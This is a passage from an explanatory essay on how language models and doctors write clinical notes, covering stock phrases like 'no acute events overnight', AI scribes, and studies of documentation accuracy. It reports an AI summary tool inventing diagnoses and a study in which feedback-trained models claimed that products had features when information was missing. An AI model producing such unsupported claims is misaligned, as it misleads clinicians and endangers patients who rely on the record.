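# Clinical text written by language models: fluent phrases and observed facts

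## Clinical notes, stock phrases and the models that write them

A clinical note is a dated, signed entry in a patient's medical record that sets out what a clinician heard, found, concluded and decided. Doctors write these notes with many stock phrases, such as "no acute events overnight", "unchanged from prior" and "in no acute distress". In the past few years, hospitals and practices have begun to use large language models to draft notes, and the models produce the same phrases. Although the notes look the same, a doctor who writes "in no acute distress" has normally looked at the patient, while a model may produce the phrase only because it is common in medical records.

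### Who reads a note

The first reader of a clinical note is the next clinician. *Assessment and Standardization of Follow-Up Notes Among Healthcare Providers*, a clinical audit from a hospital in Sudan, describes the follow-up note as a record of the patient's current status, active problems and management plan for whoever takes over. A doctor called at night may never have met the patient, and acts on what the day team wrote.

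Payers also rely on the record. In the United States, *Condition of participation* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2021, requires a hospital's records to justify admission and continued stay, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. The person responsible for the service must authenticate each entry. CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid insurance programmes, pays only hospitals that comply with such conditions.

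Courts also read clinical notes, and they ask how the writer knew what happened. Peter Ricciardi had his aortic valve replaced in Boston in July 1979 and suffered neurological difficulties afterwards. Two days after the operation, a neurology resident wrote in his chart, "during surg. episode of aortic cannula accidently out x 40-60 secs". (The cannula is the tube that returns blood from the heart-lung machine to the body.) The resident had not watched the operation and could not remember who had told him. In *Ricciardi v. the Children's Hospital Medical Center* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the note, and without it Ricciardi's case failed.

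Based on that one line in the note, his own expert would have testified that the tube came out and let air into the blood. Without it, the expert would have blamed air trapped in the heart or aorta, which is the more common cause. The judges found that nobody could trace the sentence to a person who had seen the event, though they did not find it false. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, admits routine records, including hospital charts, only if the information came from "someone with knowledge".

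A patient who reads her own note is unusually well placed to check it. She knows whether anyone put a stethoscope on her chest, though she is a poor witness to what happened while she slept. e-Patient Dave (2017), a patient advocate's blog, credits the physician Larry Weed, who published *Your Health Care and How To Manage It* in 1975, with the view that people need to take an active part in managing their own health.

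### The four parts of a SOAP note

Weed also devised the SOAP layout, which many notes still follow. The name comes from the initials of its four headings, which StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, lists as Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan.

*Subjective* contains what the patient, or someone close to the patient, reports: the complaint, its history and answers to questions about symptoms. It depends on someone having asked and listened. *Objective* contains vital signs, physical examination findings, laboratory results and images, which depend on someone having looked, touched or measured. StatPearls gives the example that "stomach pain" is a symptom and belongs under Subjective, while tenderness when the doctor presses on the abdomen is a sign and belongs under Objective. *Assessment* contains the reasoning from both to a diagnosis, and *Plan* lists what to do next.

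*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes a simple case. A patient reports a headache and poor sleep. The clinician finds normal vital signs and tender temples, concludes that stress and lack of sleep are the likely cause, and recommends a painkiller, stress management and a regular bedtime. The Assessment contains no new observation, so it can be no better than the patient's report and the examination findings, but it would still read well if the examination were deleted.

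In practice, conclusions sometimes appear in the part of the note meant for observations. A medical student in *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* recorded a patient as "appearing fluid overloaded" in the physical examination, where the assessors wanted "2+ pitting edema in the lower extremities". The assessors' wording reports the grade of a swelling that keeps a dent when pressed with a thumb. The student's wording is a conclusion, and a reader cannot tell what the student saw or felt before reaching it.

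For hospital patients, StatPearls puts "interim information", the news since the last note, under Subjective. "No acute events overnight" therefore usually appears under the heading for the patient's own account, although the evidence for it would have to come largely from night staff and monitors. StatPearls also lists the lack of an explicit place for change over time as a weakness of the SOAP format.

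Four kinds of note matter here, and they draw on different evidence:

- A **visit note** records one consultation, usually in a clinic, and draws on the conversation and the examination.
- A **daily progress note** follows a patient in hospital from one day to the next, so much of it concerns hours when its writer was somewhere else.
- In a **radiology report** a radiologist describes an image and often compares it with a *prior*, an earlier examination of the same patient.
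- A **discharge summary** closes a hospital stay. The federal rule asks for the outcome, where the patient went and the provisions for follow-up care. Its writer works largely from other people's notes.

### Why doctors use stock phrases

The phrase "lungs clear to auscultation bilaterally" means that the doctor listened to both sides of the chest with a stethoscope and heard air moving normally, without crackles or wheezes. It is much shorter than that description, and every colleague understands it the same way. Most findings on most patients are normal, so if a doctor described each one afresh, the note would be very long and the one abnormal finding would be hard to spot.

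The phrase also lets a colleague infer that somebody checked. If the note doesn't mention the lungs, the next doctor cannot know whether they sounded normal or nobody listened. This is why clinicians record a *pertinent negative*, an absence that matters for the diagnosis, such as "denies chest pain" in a patient who is short of breath. Evidence law also gives hospitals that routinely record lung examinations a reason to record the normal results. Under Rule 803, where an organisation regularly records matters of a certain kind, a party may offer the lack of an entry as proof that the thing did not happen.

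All of this works only if the doctor does the check before writing the phrase. The wording is the same for every patient, so it contains nothing specific to one examination. Long before language models arrived, doctors could already type it, paste it or leave it in a template without examining the patient. The assessors of the students' surgery notes found templates that nobody had tailored to the patient, and old examination findings copied forward after they had stopped being accurate.

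### How a language model produces a note

A language model works on tokens. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that a given model can read, such as a word, part of a word or a single character. The software hands the model an input: some instructions and, say, the transcript of a consultation. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the slightly longer text, until the note is complete. In symbols, each step supplies

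p(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, … , wᵢ₋₁),

the probability of token wᵢ given all the tokens before it.

Suppose a model drafting a hospital progress note has written "No acute events". The next word in such notes is very often "overnight", so the model gives "overnight" a high probability. It gives the word exactly the same probability if the patient had a seizure at four in the morning but the input does not mention it.

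The probabilities come from training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages. In pretraining, a model learns the distribution of language in a very large body of text. Post-training then refines the model, often to reduce false statements. The paper traces errors to the fitting of a model to a distribution of text, not to the generation of one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole texts implies a distribution over next words, and from a statistical point of view, producing one word at a time is no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. *Distributional fluency* here means that a text is probable given the training documents, whatever happened to this patient. *Grounding* is the tie between a statement and a recorded observation, measurement or utterance that supports it. A phrase can be fluent in this sense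 without being grounded, because a training note contains the doctor's words but not the examination behind them.

Developers can add laboratory values, nursing entries or an X-ray image to the model's input, but that input is still its only access to the patient.

The *AI scribe* is the most common product of this kind in the consulting room. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, describe software that listens to the conversation between patient and practitioner and generates a note, which the practitioner reviews, revises and approves. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and in current products a language model turns the transcript into a note with the usual headings. Approval makes the draft the clinician's own statement. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, report that about 30% of physician practices use such tools.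 They also point out that an AI scribe has only the audio, so it misses a wince that a human scribe in the room could see. If the doctor examines the patient in silence, the audio contains almost nothing about the examination, yet the finished note will usually have a heading for it.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source the model was given, from *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. They define *hallucination* as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the source and *extrinsic* if it adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts.

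In an invented consultation, a patient complains of pain in her left knee. A note with "right knee" contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the model had only the transcript and nobody mentioned swelling, adding "no swelling" is an extrinsic hallucination. "No swelling" may well be true, and Ji and colleagues state explicitly that extrinsic content is not always wrong.

The division came into general use through work on news summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also false. Those systems are long obsolete and the rates are a poor guide to current models, but one example is still instructive.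 A model summarising an article on the London mayoral election correctly supplied the year, 2016, which the article did not give. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions if they were true to the document and to background knowledge.

That tolerance does not extend to claims about the knee. A model can learn the year of an election from other documents, but it cannot learn from them the state of this patient's knee this morning. Background knowledge can suggest at most that similar knees in other patients are usually not swollen. "No swelling" is therefore an *unsupported observation*, a statement that reports or implies looking, measuring or comparing without evidence that this was done, whether or not the statement is true.

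Later definitions disagree on whether such a sentence is a hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) replaced the older division with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination, because categories made for single tasks no longer suited general-purpose models. Kalai and colleagues reserve the word for "plausible falsehoods" and define extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality. If the knee is not swollen, then, Ji and colleagues would still call "no swelling" a hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues would not.

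*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the view that factuality needs an external authority on the truth, whereas hallucination can be judged by whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. Testing a clinical note for factuality would therefore mean having someone at the bedside, while testing its faithfulness to the transcript takes only the two documents. The paper also warns that differences in scores between benchmarks partly reflect different definitions. This is already a problem in medicine. Topaz and colleagues cite hallucination rates of around 1–3% for AI scribes, but add that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include inconsistencies and omissions.

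### One note, sentence by sentence

In this invented case, a 68-year-old woman is on her third day in hospital with pneumonia. At eight in the morning, her doctor talks with her, reads the monitor, listens to her lungs and looks at a new chest X-ray on the screen. A blanket covers her legs throughout the visit.

| Sentence in the progress note | Where its evidence would have to come from |
|---|---|
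| "Feels better, coughing less." | Speech: the patient told the doctor. |
| "Denies chest pain." | Speech: someone asked, and she said no. |
| "No acute events overnight." | Earlier record: the night staff's entries and the stored monitor readings. |
| "Temperature 37.2 °C, oxygen saturation 95%." | Device: a thermometer and a finger sensor. |
| "In no acute distress." | Examination: a look at her. |
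| "Crackles at the right base." | Examination: a stethoscope on her back. |
| "Chest X-ray unchanged from prior." | Device and earlier record: the new image and the previous one, side by side. |
| "No leg swelling." | Nowhere: only an examination could supply it, and nobody lifted the blanket. |
| "Continue antibiotics." | Speech: the doctor announced the decision. |

An AI scribe on the doctor's phone would have had only the audio of that visit. The audio would have been a source for the cough, the chest pain and the antibiotics, and for the crackles if the doctor named them aloud. The scribe would have had only the usual wording for the night, the X-ray and the legs, unless someone mentioned them.

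## What "stable overnight" claims, and what would support it

A doctor who writes "vital signs remained stable overnight" is describing the patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation over eight hours when she was probably at home. "In no acute distress" describes one moment, normally when the doctor was at the bedside. "Will continue to monitor" is about the future, and commits someone to a task without naming them.

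The *literal content* of each phrase is what must be the case for it to be true. A reader also takes from it a *presupposition*, something taken as already settled, and an *evidential implication*, a conclusion about how the writer knows. A language model can produce the same wording, and readers can take all three from it, so it matters what evidence each one needs.

### What the wording takes for granted

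Philosophers look for presuppositions by negating a sentence and checking which of its implications remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) uses the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies that there is a knave and that he did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" still implies that there is a knave, but no longer that he did something illegal. The knave's existence is therefore a presupposition, while his crime is part of the ordinary content.

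"The X-ray is unchanged from prior" passes this test. It still presupposes an earlier X-ray when it is negated ("not unchanged"), turned into a question ("Is it unchanged?") or made a condition ("If it is unchanged, stop the antibiotics"). A radiologist also can't cancel the presupposition in the same sentence, because "unchanged from prior, but there is no prior" makes no sense.

"No acute events overnight", by contrast, does not presuppose that anyone was monitoring the patient. Its negation, "There was an acute event overnight", can be true on a ward where nobody was monitoring anyone. If a nurse finds a patient on the floor at six in the morning, there has been an acute event even if nobody saw the fall. A doctor who arrives at eight asks "Any acute events overnight?" because she was not watching.

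The word "remained" adds a different presupposition. "Vital signs did not remain stable" still takes it for granted that they were stable the evening before. The encyclopedia lists "stop" and "continue" among the words that work this way, and "remain" belongs with them. Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that the presupposition is predictable from what such verbs mean and how people use them, rather than built in as a separate part of their meaning. On either account, someone reading the negated sentence in a note would still assume that the vital signs had been stable earlier.

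Of the three phrases, only "will continue to monitor" presupposes that someone has already been monitoring the patient. Even the negated form, "we will not continue to monitor", implies this. If a model ends a clinic note with "will continue to monitor" and nobody was monitoring the patient, the plan contains a false statement about the past.

"In no acute distress" is harder to classify, and the encyclopedia discusses a similar case. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has eaten some, so by the negation test alone, the tasting looks like a presupposition. But "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't suggest this, and "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't tried it. The encyclopedia therefore recommends testing a sentence in several settings.

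"She is in no acute distress" and "She is in acute distress" both suggest that the writer has seen the patient. A doctor who phones the ward and says "If she is in acute distress, call me" does not suggest having seen her. This suggestion comes from asserting that she is or is not in distress, so it is absent when nobody asserts either.

### Why a reader infers that somebody checked

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the best-known account of how people convey more than their sentences mean. He called this additional meaning an *implicature*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, Grice assumed that people in conversation generally cooperate and follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quality, speakers should make their contributions true, and so should not convey what they believe to be false or unjustified.

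In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the question required, so the listener concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and couldn't name one without saying something for which they lacked adequate evidence.

A colleague who reads "no acute events overnight" can infer that somebody was checking on the patient and that the doctor has seen or heard the result. The colleague assumes that doctors do not write such things without evidence, and evidence about a whole night can come only from people or devices that were there. Nobody goes through these steps consciously.

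A writer can cancel this inference without contradiction, unlike a presupposition. "No acute events that the nurses know of; monitor disconnected from midnight to five" is an acceptable entry. It is also more useful than the stock phrase, because the reader learns which five hours of monitor data are missing.

Grice's theory assumes that speaker and hearer share a purpose. The encyclopedia cites critics who point out that people often have competing aims, as a defendant and a prosecutor do. This well-known weakness matters for medical records because the writer of a hospital note may not want the same thing as the insurer or the court that reads it.

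The inference also rests on what philosophers call norms of assertion, the rules for when a person may claim that something is so. The best known is the knowledge norm. Kvanvig's *Norms of Assertion* summarises Timothy Williamson's version as the rule that one shouldn't say what one doesn't know to be true, and adds that the norm remains controversial. PhilPapers' *Norms of Assertion* lists justified belief and truth alone among the rival conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* describes accounts on which the standard varies with context, with knowledge required in some settings and justified belief enough in others.

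These rival accounts differ on whether a lucky guess is acceptable. Suppose a doctor writes "no acute events overnight" without asking anyone, and the night was quiet. She has done nothing wrong if assertion requires only truth, but she has broken the rule if it requires knowledge or even justified belief.

Clinical notes seem to fall under the stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, Elizabeth Fricker applies the knowledge norm to "tellings", assertions meant to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows. A handover note is a very clear example of a telling. The American hearsay rule also suggests that the stricter standard applies, because it requires information from someone with knowledge.

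A reader has the same grounds for this reasoning when a model drafted the text, because the sentence looks the same and a clinician has signed it. The parts of each of the three phrases are as follows.

| Phrase | Literal content | Presupposition | Evidential implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vital signs remained stable overnight" | The measurements stayed within acceptable limits all night. | They were stable the evening before. | Somebody or some device took measurements during the night, and the writer knows the results. |
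| "In no acute distress" | At that moment the patient was not visibly struggling or in severe pain. | Nothing about an examination. | The writer looked at the patient. |
| "Will continue to monitor" | Somebody will go on checking the patient. | Somebody is checking already. | Somebody has decided on this and can do it. |

An order that states what to measure, how often and who is responsible would support the last phrase. No amount of patient data can replace that order. Looking at the patient is normally enough to support "in no acute distress", though people who grade AI notes disagree about whether one may infer it from a calm conversation. "Stable overnight" needs the most support because it is an *interval claim*, a statement about a whole period of time.

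### True or false, supported or unsupported

A sentence in a note can be true without being supported, and vice versa. The four cases below all concern the sentence "No acute events overnight".

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A nurse looked in every hour and a monitor ran all night. Both records are normal, and the night was quiet. | The monitor came unplugged at midnight and nobody looked in. The patient slept well. |
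| **False** | Readings at midnight and four o'clock were normal. At two, the patient's heart raced dangerously for 20 minutes. | The monitor came unplugged and nobody looked in. The patient had a seizure at two. |

The doctor with two normal readings made an honest mistake by relying on too little evidence. The doctor whose patient slept well beside an unplugged monitor wrote a true statement, so checking it against the facts cannot expose the problem. Even a reviewer who knew everything that happened on the ward that night would mark it correct. To find the problem, the reviewer has to ask how the doctor knew.

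Suppose, for illustration, that ten patients in a hundred have an acute event during the night, and a model that receives no information about the night writes "no acute events overnight" for all of them. Ninety of the hundred sentences are true, so a reviewer who checks them against the facts reports 90% accuracy. But the reader learns nothing from the sentence about whether a given patient had an event, because the chance is still 10% after she reads it.

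Suppose the reader assumes that someone checked and that such checks catch nine events out of ten. If the checks had been done, the phrase would appear in 91 notes and be wrong in one of them. The reader therefore puts the risk at about 1%, when it is 10%.

At 1%, it is reasonable for the day doctor to stop looking. She does not ring the night nurse or open the monitor's log, and she moves on to a patient who seems to need her more. If the note had left the night out, she would have had a reason to ask. Not asking directly harms the ten patients who had events.

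"No acute events overnight" can do harm even when the night was quiet. The patient who slept well spent the night beside an unplugged monitor, and the phrase hides that from the person who could have it plugged in before the next night. It also goes into the record as a finding, so a doctor trying to work out a week later when the patient began to deteriorate will count that night as stable.

### A false diagnosis is easier to contradict

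An ordinary factual error looks different. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports on a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited by letter to a diabetic eye screening, though he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they went through his record together.

They found a summary marked as written by Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to general practices for handling incoming documents. The entry dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain, shortness of breath, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and their doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

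A health service representative called it a one-off human error. A staff member had begun to correct the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

In the table, the entry is both false and unsupported, and it was caught because it was false. The patient knew he wasn't diabetic, other medical records contradicted the entry, and anyone could see that there is no Health City. Still, the practice missed the error, which led to an unnecessary appointment letter, and the employee warned that many elderly or less literate patients might never have noticed it.

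If the tool had added "lungs clear" to an accurate account of the tonsillitis, probably nobody would have noticed, because the man's lungs very likely were clear. The phrase would not have prompted a letter or contradicted any other record, and the patient would have had no reason to complain.

### How much of a night two readings cover

On most surgical wards, "vital signs stable overnight" is based on a few readings, which can easily miss a short episode of low blood pressure. If a patient has two readings four hours apart during an eight-hour night, and one 20-minute episode that starts at a random moment, a reading detects the episode only if the episode began in the 20 minutes before it. The two readings together cover 40 of the 480 minutes in which the episode could start, so the probability of detecting it is about 8%.

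More generally, with n readings in a night of T minutes, an episode of d minutes is caught with probability

P = n × d / T,

provided that the windows do not overlap or reach back before the start of the night. For an hour-long episode, the two readings give 25%. To be certain of catching every 20-minute episode, a nurse would need to take a reading every 20 minutes, or 24 in the night. Repeated episodes improve the odds less than one might expect. If a patient has five of them at independent random times, the two readings still miss all five with a probability of (11/12)⁵, or about 65%.

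*Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent* (Sun, Sessler and colleagues, 2015) compared real charts with continuous recordings. The study enrolled 1,500 patients aged 45 or over who were having noncardiac surgery, 1,250 at the Cleveland Clinic and 250 at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario. A sensor recorded each patient's oxygen saturation for up to 48 hours. Ward staff could not see these values and took their own readings as usual.

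Of the 833 patients with enough data, 37% spent at least one continuous hour below 90% saturation, even after the researchers smoothed the curve to remove brief swings. The nurses' charts, available for 594 of the Cleveland patients, showed a reading below 90% for only 5% of them. The nurses missed 214 of 237 hour-long episodes, or 90%. One patient spent 2,026 minutes below 90%, but the lowest of the 12 values in that patient's chart was 92%.

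That is worse than expected, since the nurses took a median of 5.6 readings in 24 hours, which should have caught about 23% of single hour-long episodes. The smoothing may explain part of the difference, because an accurate reading during a "low" hour could still be above 90%. Sun and colleagues also suspect that readings miss episodes because taking one usually means waking the patient, and people who breathe poorly in their sleep often breathe normally once awake. Some nurses who see a low value encourage the patient to take deep breaths, then record the better number. The chart is then accurate for the moment of the reading but a poor guide to the hours around it.

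The study probably overstates the problem for surgical patients as a whole. The equipment weighed about 33 kg, and patients who felt well tended to disconnect it, so the sicker ones supplied more of the data. The study also had no readings from before the operations, and some patients may already have had low values then.

The charts did better for blood pressure. Turan, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence, Severity, and Detection of Blood Pressure Perturbations after Abdominal Surgery*, used the same design, with hidden readings taken every minute for 48 hours, and analysed 312 patients. In 18% of them, the mean arterial pressure, the average over the heartbeat, stayed below 65 mm Hg for at least 15 minutes. Routine checks missed 47% of these patients and 96% of those with very high pressure, above 130 mm Hg for at least half an hour.

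A single 15-minute drop would escape routine checks far more often than half the time, but patients with one such drop probably have others, or longer ones, which gives the nurse more chances to catch one. The continuous monitor can also be wrong. In 34 patients, the routine checks picked up low pressure that it had not recorded. A continuous recording is still much better evidence for an interval claim than two readings.

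In a trial reported in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026) put wrist monitors on patients in two surgical wards in North Carolina. In alternating four-week blocks, nurses in one ward saw the values and received alerts, while nurses in the other worked with covered monitors and checked patients every four hours. Among the 798 patients analyzed, the median time below 90% oxygen saturation was 70.8 minutes in 48 hours with visible monitors and 103.5 minutes with covered ones. Time with low blood pressure, which was very short to begin with, did not fall significantly.

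Khanna and colleagues found fewer abnormalities than the Cleveland studies, and attribute this to different patients and perhaps to their hospital's long use of continuous monitoring. They also say it is unclear whether half an hour less of low oxygen affects a patient's health. Deaths and transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly between groups. Still, the typical patient on four-hourly checks spent more than an hour and a half of those two days below the usual alarm limit.

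*Postoperative Respiratory Impairment Is a Real Risk for Our Patients*, a medical review, cites an analysis of closed legal claims over breathing emergencies in which 42% of the events happened within two hours of a nursing assessment. If nurses checked patients every four hours and a recent check offered no protection, half of the events would be expected within two hours of the last check. The 42% figure is close to that, although cases that end in legal claims are not a representative sample.

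An experienced clinician might fairly object that nobody reads "stable overnight" so literally. Colleagues know how often nurses take readings, and understand the phrase to mean that the charted values were acceptable. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on implicature calls such cases loose use: a host who says dinner is at six has not misled anyone if it arrives at 6:01. On the loose reading, two normal values do support the phrase, and most doctors who write it after reading the chart have not misled anyone.

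Even a loose interpretation of "stable overnight" requires that somebody took measurements and that the writer looked at them, so it doesn't justify the phrase when a model's input contains no measurements. If the values are available, "blood pressure and oxygen normal at midnight and 4 a.m." is only a few words longer and lets the reader judge the four-hour gap between measurements.

### Is an unsupported observation bullshit?

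The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar must track the facts in order to hide them, while a bullshitter doesn't care what they are. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt adds that bullshit "need not be false", but it misrepresents what the speaker is up to. The term fits "no acute events overnight" beside an unplugged monitor better than "lie" or "error" does.

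Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that a chatbot is neither lying nor hallucinating when it produces a falsehood, because such programs "cannot themselves be concerned with truth" and were designed to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to deceive the audience, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth.

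Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure the indifference. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it "believes", in the sense of the probability that it assigns to a statement when someone puts it as a multiple-choice question. In symbols,

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where p is that probability, y is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false, and r is the correlation between them over many statements. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, or reverse them consistently, as a liar's would. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

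One of their experiments resembles the problem of the empty night. A model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The information given to the model showed that the product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this out. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. For Llama-3-8b, when the information was missing, the share of answers stating that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% after this training, and the share stating that this was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

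The index rose by 0.285 after this training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models could still identify the truth nearly as well as before, but reported it less consistently. The percentages do not carry over to clinical software, because the experiment used small models that are now old, another language model classified the answers, and the training rewarded the immediate satisfaction of shoppers. The design can still be used for clinical software. It separates missing information from unfavourable information and counts how often a model gives good news when information is missing.

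The index is less suitable for clinical notes because it compares a model's claims with its beliefs and doesn't account for evidence. A model with no data about the night might still assign a 90% probability to "the night was uneventful", since most nights are. If it consistently writes what it finds probable, its claims follow its beliefs and it gets a low score. The model then counts as sincere, even though no observation of the patient supports its claim about the night.

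Critics object that a model, like a thermometer, has no attitude to truth, not even indifference, and so can't be accused of bullshitting. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, disputes the use of Frankfurt's category for language models. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, whom Liang and colleagues cite, hold that AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense, so they define its bullshit by the intent of its designers. Liang and colleagues reply that a model can be said to have an "effective" belief, which shows in how it represents reality, and an "effective" intent, which shows in which outcomes it favours.

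The objection is strong against hard bullshit, which requires an intention to deceive. It doesn't rule out soft bullshit, but only because the definition is so broad that almost any text-producing machine would meet it. Nobody has to settle this question to review a medical record. A reviewer can check the nursing entries and the monitor's log to see whether they support "no acute events overnight".

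Frankfurt's idea of indifference to the truth fits people better than language models. A doctor is able to care about the truth, but one who signs "vital signs remained stable overnight" without opening the chart, because the phrase was already in the draft and nobody ever asks, does not care whether that line is true. A doctor who overlooks the same phrase in a long draft at the end of a night shift has made a mistake, though her colleagues will read the same sentence.

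## Doctors' own notes compared with what observers saw

To find out how often doctors record checks they did not make, someone has to watch them work. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, did this in two American emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. They truthfully told the doctors that they were studying how doctors take histories and examine patients, but did not mention that they would compare the notes with what they saw. Doctors who knew about the comparison might have written their notes more carefully.

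Twelve residents, licensed doctors still training in emergency medicine, each saw 20 patients under observation. Three residents withdrew their data after the researchers revealed the study's real purpose, leaving nine doctors and 180 encounters.

### What the observers could confirm

The study covered two parts of the note, the review of systems and the physical examination. The *review of systems* lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped by body system, such as cough for the lungs or nausea for the gut. The researchers checked it against audio from two recorders in the room. For the physical examination, an observer followed the doctor to the bedside and ticked off each manoeuvre on a form. Two of the 12 observers were emergency physicians and ten were undergraduates, all of whom had scored above 97% on a video test.

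When a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers classified it in the doctors' favor, raising the number of systems discussed and lowering the number documented. Even so, the recordings confirmed only 755 of the 1,961 systems that the notes listed as reviewed, or 38.5%. The notes listed a median of 14 systems, and the recordings supported a median of five.

Much of this gap comes from a single stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers counted this as a claim to have covered all 14. When they ignored the phrase and counted only the systems that doctors had listed individually, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%. Counting the phrase seems fair, because a doctor who writes it is claiming that someone asked about those systems. But the median encounter lasted 6.6 minutes, which would allow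 28 seconds for each of the 14 systems and no time to examine the patient.

For the physical examination, the researchers counted only wording that implied a visible act. They counted "lungs clear to auscultation", which requires a stethoscope, but not "respirations unlabored". They left out the general-appearance and psychiatric headings, which rarely contained anything an observer could verify, so the study provides little evidence about phrases like "in no acute distress". Observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems with verifiable findings. The median number of systems was eight documented and 5.5 confirmed.

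The unconfirmed examinations were far from random. The researchers compared three groups of patients and counted how often a documented examination of each body region had no observation behind it:

| Reason for the visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitourinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
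| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Doctors nearly always examined the part of the body the patient came in about. They seldom looked in the throat of a patient with abdominal pain, but they often recorded a throat examination in the note anyway. This probably does no harm most of the time. The more worrying cases are the four patients with chest pain or shortness of breath whose heart and lung examination observers did not see.

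### "Unconfirmed" does not mean "false"

UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*, a press summary from the lead researcher's university, describes half of the content as inaccurate. The paper is necessarily more careful, because an examination may have taken place even if the observer did not see it, and a throat that nobody inspected may well be normal.

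Jetté and Kwon point out in their invited commentary, *Electronic Health Records*, that students without medical training could miss a manoeuvre or not recognise an unusual version of it. Doctors may also have gone back to a patient without an observer. Pairs of observers who watched the same 53 examinations agreed 96.8% of the time, but two students can overlook the same thing.

The table gives some reason to trust the observers. They confirmed all eight ear, nose and throat examinations in patients who came in with ear, nose or throat complaints, so they could evidently recognize one. But eight is a small number, and doctors presumably spend longer examining a sore throat when it is the reason for the visit. Being watched would also, if anything, have encouraged the doctors to examine patients more thoroughly than usual.

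The sample is a bigger problem. All nine doctors were residents from one training programme, so the 53.2% figure can't be generalised to American medicine. Another study does support the finding that doctors document more than they do. In Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), *How accurate is the medical record?*, actors posing as patients secretly recorded their visits to 36 physicians in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The 105 notes contained 181 findings that "did not take place", or 1.7 per note, and left out 455 findings that belonged in them.

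Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared notes with transcripts of 49 video-recorded VA visits by real patients. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that the reviewers could not verify, yet the same reviewers gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy. Some of the unverified observations may have been real, since a transcript does not record a silent examination.

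### Templates, copying and billing

Doctors produced these notes without a language model. A doctor can select a template for a normal examination, and the software inserts a full set of normal findings, such as a regular heartbeat, clear lungs and a soft abdomen. The doctor is then supposed to change or delete whatever does not apply. If the doctor skips part of the examination and forgets to edit the template, the note still contains a normal finding for that part, which would simply be missing from a note written from scratch.

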